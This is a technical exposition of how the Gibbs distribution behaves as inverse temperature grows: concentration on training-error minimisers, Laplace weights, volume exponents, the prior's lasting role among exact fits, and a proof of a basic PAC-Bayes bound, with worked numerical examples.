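With the error (w − 1)² and the bell-curve prior, the Gibbs distribution is also a bell curve, with mean 2β/(1 + 2β) and variance 1/(1 + 2β). At β = 100 about 84% of draws lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and at β = 1,000 more than 99.99% do, although the probability of drawing exactly w = 1 is zero at every finite β.

The right notion of limit here is *weak convergence*, which means that the average of every bounded continuous function of the hypothesis converges. Weak convergence to a point mass at w = 1 means that every interval around 1 eventually has almost all the probability, even though the point 1 has probability zero at every finite inverse temperature.

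Perlaza and colleagues overlook this in one lemma, which states that the probability of the set of minimisers tends to 1 whether or not the prior gives that set positive probability. This is false if V(0) = 0, because the probability is zero at every finite β. The mistake carries over to their theorem that the fraction of draws with training error at or below the mean m(β) tends to 1. In the one-weight example, that fraction tends to about 68%. They also conclude that some β brings the draws as close to L̂_min as desired, with any probability below 1. This is still correct, because it follows from the concentration bound above.

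The single-minimiser limit needs three conditions. The training error must be continuous, the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the minimiser, and outside each neighbourhood the training error must exceed L̂_min by at least some fixed positive amount. The bound then applies directly, because any draw outside a neighbourhood has training error at least that far above L̂_min. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, in *A Characterization of Probabilities with Full Support and the Laplace Method*, prove the limit for any continuous function with one optimum on the prior's support (the smallest closed set with prior probability 1), if the support is compact (on the real line, closed and bounded). Two priors with the same compact support therefore lead to the same limit, however differently they spread probability over it.

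Without the third condition, the draws may not all concentrate at the minimiser. Suppose the training error is w²/(1 + w⁴), which is zero only at w = 0 but falls back towards zero as |w| grows, and the prior is the Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails. Replacing w by 1/w changes neither the error nor the prior, so half the Gibbs probability lies outside the interval from −1 to 1 at every β. As β grows, that half moves off to infinity while the other half concentrates at the unique minimiser.

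### Several isolated minima

Now suppose that the training error reaches L̂_min at several separate points. The method for this case, *Laplace's method*, replaces the function near each minimum by a parabola. Near a minimiser wᵢ with curvature (second derivative) Hᵢ,

L̂(w) ≈ L̂_min + ½ Hᵢ (w − wᵢ)².

At large β only weights very close to wᵢ contribute, and over so short a distance the prior density p is nearly constant. The contribution to Z_β is then

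exp(−βL̂_min) × p(wᵢ) × C/√(βHᵢ),

where C ≈ 2.51 is the area under the curve exp(−u²/2). Everything except p(wᵢ) and Hᵢ is the same at each minimum and cancels when we normalise. With d weights, the determinant of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) replaces Hᵢ. So the limit puts probability on each minimiser in proportion to

p(wᵢ) / √det Hᵢ.

Bras credits this result to Hwang's *Laplace's Method Revisited* (1980), which treated the limit as a case of weak convergence. The result requires finitely many minimisers, each with a positive definite Hessian (positive curvature in every direction), and a training error that exceeds L̂_min by a fixed margin away from the minimisers.

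Suppose the empirical risk has two global minima, with curvatures 1 and 4 and equal prior density. Their weights are in the ratio 1/√1 to 1/√4, or 2 to 1, so the limit gives probability 2/3 to the flatter minimum and 1/3 to the sharper one. ERM treats the two as tied, but the Gibbs limit favours the flatter one because more prior probability lies on nearby parameters with almost the same risk.

As at finite β, the result does not depend on how we write the parameters. If we use u = 2w instead of w, the prior density halves and the curvature falls to a quarter, so p/√H stays the same. A weight based on flatness alone would depend on that choice.

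De Bortoli and Desolneux (2022), in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*, illustrate the weights with the square of the polynomial x(x − 0.5)(x − 1.7)(x − 2.5) as the energy and a flat reference measure in place of a prior. Here 1/√H is proportional to one over the absolute slope of the polynomial at each root, so the four roots, from left to right, get about 22%, 38%, 28% and 12% of the mass in the limit. They then multiply the reference density by the absolute slope, which gives the four roots equal weight in the limit, and draw 10,000 samples from each version at β = 1,000.

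The formula applies only to exact ties. Suppose that the flatter minimum, with curvature 1, has a training error 0.001 higher than the sharper one. A draw is then about 2 × exp(−0.001β) times as likely to land near the flatter minimum as near the sharper one. The flatter minimum remains more probable until β reaches about 693, and its probability tends to zero as β increases further. With 100 weights, each having curvature 1 at the flatter minimum and 4 at the sharper one, the factor 2 becomes 2¹⁰⁰ and the switch comes at about β = 69,000. So a limit theorem can be a poor guide to where the draws land at a large but finite β.

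### Minima of different shape

Some minima are flatter than a parabola. For example, w⁴ has zero second derivative at its minimum w = 0, so the Laplace weight p/√H would be infinite there. We can still compare minima by the prior volume near them. The training error w² is within ε of its minimum when |w| ≤ ε^(1/2), and w⁴ is within ε when |w| ≤ ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, these intervals have half-widths 0.01 and 0.1.

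Suppose a model has a quadratic and a quartic minimum, well separated, at the same height and with equal prior density p. Leaving out the common factor, the quadratic minimum contributes 1.77 p/β^(1/2) to the partition function and the quartic one contributes 1.81 p/β^(1/4). The ratio of the quartic contribution to the quadratic one is 1.02 × β^(1/4), which grows without limit as β increases.

| β | Probability near the quadratic minimum | Probability near the quartic minimum |
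|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 100,000,000 | 1% | 99% |

In the limit, the draws fall at the quartic minimum with probability 1. This holds even if the prior density is 1,000 times higher at the quadratic minimum, but the two minima then become equally probable only at a β of about 10¹².

The *volume exponent* λ makes this comparison general. It is the power at which prior volume shrinks near the minimum:

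V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ for small ε,

sometimes with an extra factor that is a power of ln(1/ε). More precisely, λ is the limit of ln V(ε)/ln ε as ε tends to zero. When the training error is an analytic function (one that equals its power series) and the prior density is smooth and positive, this number is the *real log canonical threshold* of algebraic geometry. Singular learning theory usually applies the same definition to the population risk.

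| Minimisers | λ |
|---|---|
| A set with positive prior probability | 0 |
| An isolated point, quadratic in all d weights | d/2 |
| An isolated point, quartic in one weight | 1/4 |
| A smooth k-dimensional surface among d weights, quadratic in the directions across it | (d − k)/2 |

The exponent controls the partition function. Writing Z_β as an integral over levels of training error gives

exp(βL̂_min) × Z_β = β × integral from 0 to ∞ of exp(−βt) V(t) dt,

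which behaves like a constant times β^(−λ). Hence −ln Z_β ≈ βL̂_min + λ ln β, and since the slope of −ln Z_β is the mean training error,

m(β) ≈ L̂_min + λ/β.

A model with 1,000 weights and one quadratic minimum has a mean training error about 500/β above L̂_min. If its minimisers instead form a 900-dimensional surface, the excess is about 50/β. KL(G_β, π) grows like λ ln β, so it tends to infinity unless λ = 0.

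When a model has several minima, we can compute an exponent λ from the prior volume near each. The draws concentrate at the minima with the smallest λ, because β^(−λ) shrinks most slowly there. Bras restates a 2010 theorem of Athreya and Hwang that makes this precise. Suppose that near each minimiser, β times the training error above its minimum converges to a fixed function g when we measure coordinate j in units of β^(−αⱼ). A quadratic direction has α = 1/2 and a quartic one has α = 1/4. Under an integrability condition, the minimisers with the smallest sum of the αⱼ get all the probability, each in proportion to its integral of exp(−g).

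By the same theorem, the draws around a single minimiser spread over a distance of order β^(−αⱼ) in direction j, and after rescaling, their density is proportional to exp(−g). This density is Gaussian only if g is quadratic. *Asymptotic Analysis of Gaussian Integrals. I* (Ellis and Rosen, 1982) also obtains non-Gaussian limits at degenerate minima when the prior is a Gaussian distribution over functions.

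Finding the exponents can be hard. Bras gives a procedure for computing them from the derivatives at a minimum of polynomial order up to 8, and shows that from order 10 onwards it can fail without extra assumptions. De Bortoli and Desolneux note that for general analytic functions the exponents come from resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry, and usually have no closed form. Some functions, such as exp(−1/w²), are flatter at their minimum than any power of w. The set where this function is below ε has prior volume of order 1/√ln(1/ε), so λ = 0 even though the minimiser is a single point.

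### Curves and surfaces of minimisers

Models with more weights than they need often have curves or surfaces of minimisers. Hwang proves that if the minimisers form a union of smooth compact manifolds (curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues), then under smoothness conditions the limit puts all its probability on the pieces of highest dimension. This happens because those pieces have the smallest volume exponent λ. In the plane, for example, a quadratic valley around a circle has λ = 1/2 and an isolated quadratic minimum has λ = 1, so the circle's probability exceeds the point's by a factor of order √β.

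Within a surface, the limit has a density proportional to p/√det H_N, where H_N contains only the second derivatives in directions perpendicular to the surface. De Bortoli and Desolneux reach the same density for training errors of the form ‖F(w)‖², where F(w) is a vector that is zero at every minimiser. The squared error of a model that can fit all its data has this form, with F listing the prediction errors. Here √det H_N is proportional to the generalised Jacobian of F, which measures how fast the prediction errors change as w leaves the surface.

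In one of their examples, F = w₁² + 4w₂² − 1, whose zeros form an ellipse twice as long as it is high. The Jacobian is 2 at the ends of the long axis and 4 at the ends of the short one, so under a flat reference measure the limit is twice as dense at the ends of the long axis as at the ends of the short one. In a simulation with 90 million steps at β = 1,000, multiplying the reference density by the Jacobian made the samples uniform along the ellipse.

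The distortion disappears if the valley has the same width everywhere. *A generalization of Laplace's method* (Hwang, 1981) treats a quadratic error and a Gaussian prior, for which the minimisers can form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set. The limit is then the prior conditioned on that set, which is also Gaussian. The set is unbounded, so the theorem on compact manifolds doesn't cover this case. Neither do the results of De Bortoli and Desolneux, which assume that ‖F‖ grows at least like a power of the distance from the origin. Many neural networks don't meet this assumption. In a network with rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, so the minimisers extend to infinity.

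Sets of minimisers that cross themselves aren't manifolds. Consider the smallest two-layer network, which predicts w₁w₂x, with one training example x = 1 and y = 0. Its squared error is (w₁w₂)², and the minimisers are the two axes. With a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1 in each weight,

V(ε) = √ε × ( 1 + ½ ln(1/ε) ),

so λ = 1/2, with a logarithmic factor. At a point (w₁, 0) the curvature across the axis is 2w₁², so the Laplace density along the axis is proportional to 1/|w₁|, which has an infinite integral near the crossing. The limit is therefore a point mass at the origin. Convergence is extremely slow: the probability that both weights lie within 0.1 of zero is about 42% at β = 10⁶ and 69% at β = 10¹². In this example every minimiser predicts 0 for every x, so the slow movement along the axes has no effect on the predictions.

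### When the limit is not an ERM solution

Perlaza and colleagues call a prior *coherent* if, for every level above the infimum of the training error over all hypotheses, it gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses with training error below that level. L̂_min then equals that infimum. With an incoherent prior, the draws concentrate on the hypotheses with the lowest training error that the prior allows. For the error (w − 1)² and a uniform prior between −1 and 0.5, the draws concentrate at w = 0.5, where the training error is 0.25.

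Neither coherence nor consistency implies the other. The bell-curve prior for the same error is coherent but not consistent, since it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the minimiser but zero probability to the minimiser itself. A prior with finite support that leaves out the ERM solution is consistent but not coherent.

A prior density that is positive everywhere guarantees coherence when the training error is continuous, but not in general. Take the rule "predict yes if wx ≥ 0" and two training examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both labelled yes. The weight w = 0 gets both right, so ERM returns it. Every other weight gets exactly one wrong. Under a Gaussian prior, w = 0 has probability zero, so the Gibbs distribution equals the prior at every β, and every draw has training error 1/2.

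A different failure occurs when ERM has no solution. For the one-weight loss ln(1 + exp(−w)), the prior volume of weights with loss below any positive level is positive, so the training error of the draws tends to zero, but the weights grow without bound. With the standard bell-curve prior, the most probable weight is about 3.4 at β = 100, 7.2 at β = 10,000 and 11.4 at β = 1,000,000. The probability of any bounded interval of weights tends to zero, so the distribution has no weak limit. The web article *Under what conditions do Gibbs measures concentrate on the minimizers*, which restates Hwang's 1980 results, lists the existence of a minimiser as a necessary condition for weak convergence. The article's proof omits the prior volume from the concentration bound, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that step.

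Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with this kind of loss, has the same problem whenever a linear rule separates the two classes perfectly, because scaling up that rule's weights always reduces the loss. The weights then have no limit, although the classifier may still have one. To bring the training loss down to order 1/β, the weight vector has to give every training example a score of at least about ln β on the correct side. Among such vectors, a Gaussian prior centred on zero with the same variance for every weight gives the highest density to the shortest, which points in the direction with the widest margin between the classes. Any other direction needs a longer vector, and the resulting drop in log prior density grows like (ln β)², so the probability of that direction tends to zero. The predicted labels therefore converge to those of the maximum-margin classifier, except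 for inputs exactly on its boundary.

### How fast the limit arrives

De Bortoli and Desolneux measure the distance from G_β to its limit by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a training error of the form ‖F(w)‖ᵏ, with the growth assumption above and a Jacobian that is nowhere zero on the minimisers, the distance is at most a constant times β^(−1/k). The bound also holds with a prior density that is positive on the minimisers and doesn't change too abruptly. Halving the bound takes four times the β for a quadratic error (k = 2) and sixteen times for k = 4. The theorem doesn't give the constant as a number, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular β is large enough.

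Training error converges faster than the weights. In the one-weight example at β = 100, a typical draw is about 0.07 from the minimiser but has a training error of about 0.005. De Bortoli and Desolneux explain that this happens because a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, which improves the rate in the quadratic case from 1/√β to 1/β.

All these rates are for exact draws from G_β. Algorithms that move through the weight space in small random steps can get stuck in a local minimum, and the theory of simulated annealing, which raises β during the search, gives an idea of how many steps they need. De Bortoli and Desolneux describe its standard cooling schedule, in which β grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling β means squaring the number of steps.

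## Does the prior stop mattering at low temperature?

At low temperature, the prior has little effect on the choice between two hypotheses when one fits the data better, but it still matters among hypotheses that fit equally well, and a model with more parameters than data points has infinitely many of those. Papers on the Gibbs distribution often say that the prior stops mattering, which is true only in the first case. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* states that as the inverse temperature tends to infinity the prior "becomes negligible" and the algorithm converges to standard ERM. *A Composite Bayesian Risk--Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) similarly describes the posterior at a large β as "driven almost entirely by the samples".

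### The odds between two hypotheses

The partition function cancels when we divide one Gibbs probability by another:

G_β(h)/G_β(h′) = π(h)/π(h′) × exp( −β ( L̂(h) − L̂(h′) ) ).

Suppose the prior favours h but h has the higher training error. The odds on h then fall as β grows, and they reach 1 at

β = ln( π(h)/π(h′) ) / ( L̂(h) − L̂(h′) ).

In the example with hypotheses A, B and C, the prior odds on A against B are 10 to 1 and their training errors differ by 0.05, so the crossover is at β = ln 10/0.05 ≈ 46. The crossover is at β ≈ 90 against C, where the prior odds are 90 to 1, and at β ≈ 44 against B and C together, where the odds are 9 to 1. The table for this example gave A a probability of almost exactly one half at β ≈ 44. Because the crossover depends on the logarithm of the prior odds, even odds of a million to one would only move it to about 276.

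Under the 0-1 loss, each extra mistake divides the odds by exp(β/n). The table gives the number of extra mistakes needed to offset prior odds of 1,000 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 6.9.

| β | Factor per extra mistake | Extra mistakes needed |
|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 1.1 | 70 |
| n | 2.7 | 7 |
| 10n | 22,000 | 1 |

So any finite prior preference for a hypothesis with strictly higher training error is outweighed once β is large enough. But if the prior gives h′ probability zero, the prior odds are infinite and there is no crossover. If the two training errors are equal, the exponential is 1 at every β, so B stays nine times as probable as C.

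A formula in the appendix of *Information-theoretic Characterizations* conflicts with the claim in the paper's introduction. When the training error has several isolated minima, the formula gives each one a limiting probability proportional to its prior density. It also omits the curvature factor from Laplace's method, so it is correct only if the Hessians at the minima have equal determinants.

### Predictions that the data leave open

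*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set. A learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions agree with these examples, and each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them. With a uniform prior over all functions, each value therefore has probability 1/19 in the limit. The same is true at every β, because the exponent depends only on f(4), f(8) and f(11).

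Now let the prior be uniform on the 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀, with arithmetic modulo 19. Only f(x) = x fits all three examples, so the limit predicts f(0) = 0. Suppose instead that the prior is uniform on the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Again exactly one fits, x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, and it predicts f(0) = 9. Both priors give zero training error on the same data, so the predictions differ only because the priors do. If the prior splits its probability equally between the two families, 0 and 9 remain equally probable in the limit, and a fourth example is needed to distinguish them.

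Ebtekar and colleagues use the example to argue that a learner cannot predict anything about unseen inputs without an *inductive bias*, a preference for some functions that does not come from the data. A uniform prior over all functions does not avoid the problem, since it amounts to assuming that the seen inputs carry no information about the unseen ones.

### Linear regression with a Gaussian prior

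In linear regression we can compute the whole Gibbs distribution. The model predicts w·x, the sum of each weight times the matching input, and the loss is the squared error. The prior on the weights is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in every direction. The exponent is then quadratic in w, so G_β is also Gaussian. Its mean is the w that minimises

L̂(w) + ‖w − μ‖²/(2βσ²).

With μ = 0 this is *ridge regression*, a least-squares fit with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. The penalty coefficient, 1/(2βσ²), shrinks as β grows. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* notes that the means of Gibbs distributions with a quadratic loss reproduce kernel ridge regression and networks in which only the last layer is trained.

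If the data determine the weights, the shrinking penalty does remove the prior's influence, and the mean tends to the ordinary least-squares solution. With more weights than examples, the data leave some directions free. Take two weights and a single example, x = (1, 1) and y = 2, with a prior variance of 1. Every w with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits exactly. For a prior mean of (0, 0), the Gibbs mean is

4β/(4β + 1) × (1, 1),

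which is (0.8, 0.8) at β = 1 and tends to (1, 1). The variance along the direction (1, 1) is 1/(1 + 4β), which tends to zero. Along (1, −1) it is 1 at every β, because moving in that direction does not change the fit. The limit is the prior conditioned on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, as for any quadratic error with a Gaussian prior.

Moving the prior mean to (3, 0) moves the limit too.

| Prior mean | Gibbs mean at β = 1 | Gibbs mean in the limit | Limiting prediction at (2, 2) | Limiting prediction at (1, 0) |
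|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.8) | (1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | (2.6, −0.4) | (2.5, −0.5) | 4 | 2.5 |

The limiting mean is the point on the line closest to the prior mean. In the limit, the two priors lead to the same prediction for the input (2, 2), which is a multiple of the training input, but to different predictions for (1, 0). For (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the training input, the predictions have the same distribution at every temperature as under the prior.

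When the prior mean is zero, the limiting mean is the shortest weight vector that fits the data. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) calls this the minimum-norm interpolator and notes that gradient methods often converge to it from a suitable starting point. The prior's shape matters as well as its centre. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, select among exact fits with priors proportional to exp(−‖w‖ₚᵖ/τ), where ‖w‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute weights. If the example is x = (1, 2) and y = 2, the most probable weights in the limit are (0.4, 0.8) for p = 2, the Gaussian case, and (0, 1) for p = 1, which favours weights of exactly zero.

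Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, work out the low-temperature limit for networks that multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. Such a network still predicts θ·x for some vector θ, but a Gaussian prior on each matrix gives θ a non-Gaussian prior. As in the plain model, the part of θ in the span of the training inputs must equal the minimum-norm interpolator. But the data also affect the part of θ perpendicular to the training inputs, because the prior makes the sizes of the two parts dependent.

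As a simplified case, suppose the two weights in the earlier example have a common standard deviation, which is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Given y = 2, the limit has variance about 4.6 along (1, −1). Given y = 8, a standard deviation of 1 is almost impossible, and the variance along (1, −1) rises to 9. The example affects the variance in that direction only through what it reveals about the common standard deviation. In Hanin and Zlokapa's networks, if the width is much larger than the depth and the number of examples, the strength of this effect depends only on depth times number of examples divided by width. The architecture is therefore part of the prior, and it still affects new predictions in the limit.

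### A prior that narrows as β rises

So far the prior has stayed fixed while β grew. Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, point out that cooling enhances the prior's role in distributing probability among the exact fits. They write the prior as exp(−R(w)/τ), where R is a penalty such as the squared distance from a preferred point, and also let the prior's own temperature τ go to zero. The result depends on which temperature falls faster. In the regression example with prior mean (3, 0), τ corresponds to the variance σ², and the Gibbs mean is

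(3, 0) − ( 4βσ²/(4βσ² + 1) ) × (0.5, 0.5).

If β goes to infinity first and σ² then goes to zero, the draws converge to (2.5, −0.5), the exact fit with the lowest penalty. If σ² goes to zero first, they converge to (3, 0) regardless of the data. If βσ² stays equal to 1 while β grows, they converge to (2.6, −0.4), which lies between these two points and does not fit the data exactly.

The last case is common in practice, because many people train models on the loss L̂(w) + λ‖w‖² with a fixed λ (weight decay). A Gibbs distribution with this whole loss in the exponent equals the one with L̂ alone and a Gaussian prior of variance 1/(2βλ), which narrows as β grows. In the example with prior mean (0, 0) and λ = 0.5, the distribution's mean is (0.8, 0.8) and the error there is 0.16 at every β. To match a fixed prior of variance σ², λ has to fall as β rises. *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex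 Learning* (2017), which studies gradient training with added noise, therefore uses the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 1/(βσ²).

### Why large models need a larger β

The crossover formula compares two hypotheses, but many worse hypotheses can together have more probability than a good one. In the earlier example of 361 functions a₁x + a₀ with a uniform prior, f(x) = x gets all three examples right, 54 functions get one right and 306 get none right. At β = n = 3, f(x) = x is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as each function with two mistakes and e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as each with three. Yet it has only about 4% of the total probability, because there are 360 others. Its probability reaches 99% at β ≈ 13.

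With continuous weights, prior volume replaces the number of hypotheses, and the magnitude of its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of weights that the data constrain. In the earlier one-weight example, the prior probability of lying within 0.1 of the minimiser was about 0.048. For 100 such independent weights, the probability that every one lies within 0.1 of its minimiser is 0.048¹⁰⁰, or about e⁻³⁰³, and for a million weights it is about e⁻³,⁰³⁰,⁰⁰⁰.

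Suppose the training error is the average of (wᵢ − 1)² over d weights, each with a standard bell-curve prior. The Gibbs distribution then treats the weights independently, and each one has an inverse temperature of β/d. The mean training error depends only on that ratio:

m(β) = 1/(1 + 2β/d) + 1/(1 + 2β/d)².

Reducing it to 0.01 requires β = 50d, which is 50 for one weight, 5,000 for a hundred weights and 50 million for a million weights.

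*Non-convex learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) has a similar result for a broad class of smooth losses, with a flat reference measure in place of the prior. The mean training error is within

(d/(2β)) × ln( (eM/m) × (bβ/d + 1) )

of its minimum once β is at least 2/m. Here M is an upper limit on the curvature, and m and b describe how quickly the loss rises far from the origin. If these constants do not change with d, the bound depends only on β/d, so twice as many weights need twice the β for the same guarantee.

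Weights that the data do not constrain at all add nothing to the volume exponent, so a very large network may need a much smaller β than an estimate based on its number of weights would give.

For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, Maurer takes 10,000 training examples, a test error of 1% and β ≈ 100,000. He calculates that his error bound would account for this result if the prior gave training errors below 0.001 a total probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. He notes that nobody could check this probability by drawing hypotheses from the prior. If it is correct and some hypotheses have zero training error, the concentration bound for G_β guarantees a training error below 0.002 in 99% of draws once β is about 105,000, roughly ten times the number of examples.

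### More data or a higher β

A learner can make the data override the prior by collecting more examples while keeping the weight per example, β/n, fixed, as Bayes' rule does with β = n, or by raising β on the same examples. Both increase β in the exponent, but collecting more examples also brings the training errors closer to the population risks, while raising β on the same examples makes the distribution more sensitive to chance features of the sample.

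If neither happens to β, extra data may not weaken the prior at all. *Information-theoretic Characterizations* works through the estimation of a mean with a squared loss and a Gaussian prior of variance σ². From its formula, the Gibbs mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean, and the weight on the prior mean is

1/(1 + 2βσ²).

The weight on the prior mean does not depend on the number of examples. With σ² = 1 and β = 10, it is 1/21, about 5%, for ten examples or ten million.

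The order in which n and β go to infinity can change the answer. Suppose the task is to predict yes or no, and a random fifth of the recorded labels are wrong, so the true rule has 20% training error. The prior gives probability 1/2 to the true rule and spreads the other half over random tables, each of which fixes an answer for every possible input by coin toss. If inputs never repeat, a table is right half the time on new inputs, however well it fits the training data.

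When exactly 20% of the training labels are wrong, the contributions to the partition function are

- ½ × exp(−0.2β) from the true rule, and
- ½ × ( (1 + exp(−β/n))/2 )ⁿ from all the tables together.

If n goes to infinity first, with β fixed, the tables' contribution tends to ½ × exp(−β/2). The odds on the true rule then tend to exp(0.3β), so its probability tends to 1 as β increases. If β goes to infinity first, with n fixed, the true rule's contribution tends to zero, but the tables' contribution tends to ½ × 2⁻ⁿ, because a few tables reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. All the draws are then memorised tables that predict no better than a coin toss. This happens at every n, so collecting more data after cooling never helps.

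If β grows in proportion to n, then for large n the true rule gets more weight than the tables when β/n is below about 3.28, and less when it is above. With 100 examples, the two weights are equal at β ≈ 328. Raising the prior odds on the true rule from 1 to 1,000 moves this point to about 370, and the shift is about 42 for any large n, so the prior odds matter less relative to n as n grows. The prior volume of the tables that fit, 2⁻ⁿ, always matters, because it shrinks exponentially in n and so does the factor that penalises mistakes.

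The order in which β and n go to infinity matters even in a regular model with one minimiser and no memorisation. *Information-theoretic Characterizations* points out that if β = n and both go to infinity, the Gibbs algorithm becomes the Bayesian posterior, not ERM. Its draws then scatter around the ERM solution at a distance of order 1/√n, the same order as the ERM solution's typical distance from the best parameter value. If β goes to infinity first, the scatter disappears and only the error of the ERM solution remains.

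Theorems about growing n also put conditions on the prior. *Gibbs posterior convergence and the thermodynamic formalism* (2019) proves that the posterior concentrates around a limiting set as n grows, and treats β tending to infinity separately. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) gives rates at which the posterior contracts around the best hypotheses, provided the prior does not vanish too quickly near them.

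### Changing the parameters

A change of parameters leaves the Gibbs distribution over prediction rules the same only if the prior still gives every set of rules the same probability as before. For a single weight w that we rewrite in terms of u, this means that the density has to change:

new density at u = old density at w × |dw/du|.

People often skip this step and put a standard bell curve on each weight in whatever units the model uses, so changing the units changes the prior on prediction rules. In the regression example with x = (1, 1) and y = 2, suppose the first input is a length in metres. Recording it in decimetres gives x = (10, 1), and the new first weight u₁ is w₁/10. Transforming the prior correctly gives u₁ a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limiting mean still corresponds to w = (1, 1). A standard bell curve on u₁ instead gives w₁ a standard deviation of 10, and the limiting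 mean moves to about w = (1.98, 0.02). For a new case with a length of one metre and a second input of 0, the prediction changes from 1 to 1.98. Lowering the temperature does not remove this difference, because both posteriors fit the training example perfectly in the limit.

Maurer uses the same point to answer an objection to the idea that models in wide minima predict well. The objection is that a change of parameters can turn a wide minimum into a narrow one without changing the function the model computes. Maurer replies that the prior has to change along with the parameters. The transformed prior may look very irregular, but the neighbourhood of each minimum has exactly the same volume under it as before.

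## What does a PAC-Bayes bound promise, and why does the Gibbs distribution minimise it?

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the population risk of a randomised predictor. The learner can compute the bound from the training data, and it holds with high probability over the draw of the training sample. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the prior and posterior, although the bound doesn't use Bayes' rule. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a forerunner in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. Olivier Catoni's 2007 monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* is the other main early source.

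For a single hypothesis fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the population risk. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ).

With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.12. A learner who chooses h after looking at the data can't use this inequality directly, because the choice favours hypotheses that fit the sample well by chance. With M hypotheses the usual remedy is a *union bound*, which allows each hypothesis a failure probability of δ/M, so that all M inequalities hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This replaces ln(1/δ) by ln(M/δ). Alquier gives an example with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best training error of 0.26, for which the upper bound on the population risk is 0.26 + 0.062 = 0.322.

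The union bound is useless for an infinite set of hypotheses. PAC-Bayes theorems replace ln M by KL(ρ, π), where ρ is the distribution from which the learner draws. The simplest one, which Alquier credits to a preprint by Catoni, is for losses between 0 and 1. Fix a prior π, an inverse temperature β and a δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every distribution ρ satisfies

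E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L̂] + β/(8n) + ( KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ) )/β.

### The proof

The proof has four steps. The first is a *change of measure*, which replaces an average under ρ by an average under the prior. For any function f of the hypothesis,

E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ, π) + ln E_π[exp(f)].

This follows from the variational identity behind the Gibbs distribution, since the two sides differ by a KL divergence. Setting f = β(L − L̂) gives

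β( E_ρ[L] − E_ρ[L̂] ) ≤ KL(ρ, π) + ln W, where W = E_π[ exp( β(L − L̂) ) ].

W depends on the training sample but not on ρ. It is large if the sample makes many hypotheses look much better than they are, and the other three steps show that this is rare.

Second, take one fixed hypothesis and average over possible samples. Hoeffding's lemma gives

average over samples of exp( β(L(h) − L̂(h)) ) ≤ exp( β²/(8n) ).

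A loss between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so the average of n independent losses has variance at most 1/(4n). The right-hand side is exactly what we would get if the generalisation gap followed a bell curve with that variance.

Third, we average both sides over hypotheses drawn from the prior and exchange the order of the two averages. The left-hand side becomes the average of W over samples, so this average is at most exp(β²/(8n)).

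Fourth, apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

ln W ≤ β²/(8n) + ln(1/δ).

Putting this into the first step and dividing by β gives the theorem.

The proof also shows why the bound covers every ρ at once. Chance enters only through W. If W is small for the observed sample, the change of measure gives the bound for every ρ, including one chosen using that sample. So the learner can minimise the right-hand side over ρ, and the bound still holds for the minimiser.

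### Why the prior can't depend on the sample

Suppose the papaya learner from earlier has 10,000 examples and uses a prior that puts all its probability on the rule that memorises them. With ρ equal to this prior, the KL divergence and the training error are both 0. At δ = 0.05 and β = 490, the right-hand side of the theorem would be 0.012, but the rule's true error is 1/2.

The third step fails here because exchanging the two averages requires the same prior for every sample, and this prior changes with the sample. W is then exp(β/2), about e²⁴⁵, for practically every sample, but the proof requires its average to be at most e³.

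Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, show that the theorem needs a data-free prior only for this exchange. A learner can use a data-dependent prior if some other argument limits the average of W. They give such an argument for a prior that is itself a Gibbs distribution computed from the sample, and the resulting bound has an extra term that grows with that prior's inverse temperature. Alquier describes another approach, based on *differential privacy*. The bound still holds, with extra terms, if replacing one training example can change the probability of any choice of prior by only a small factor.

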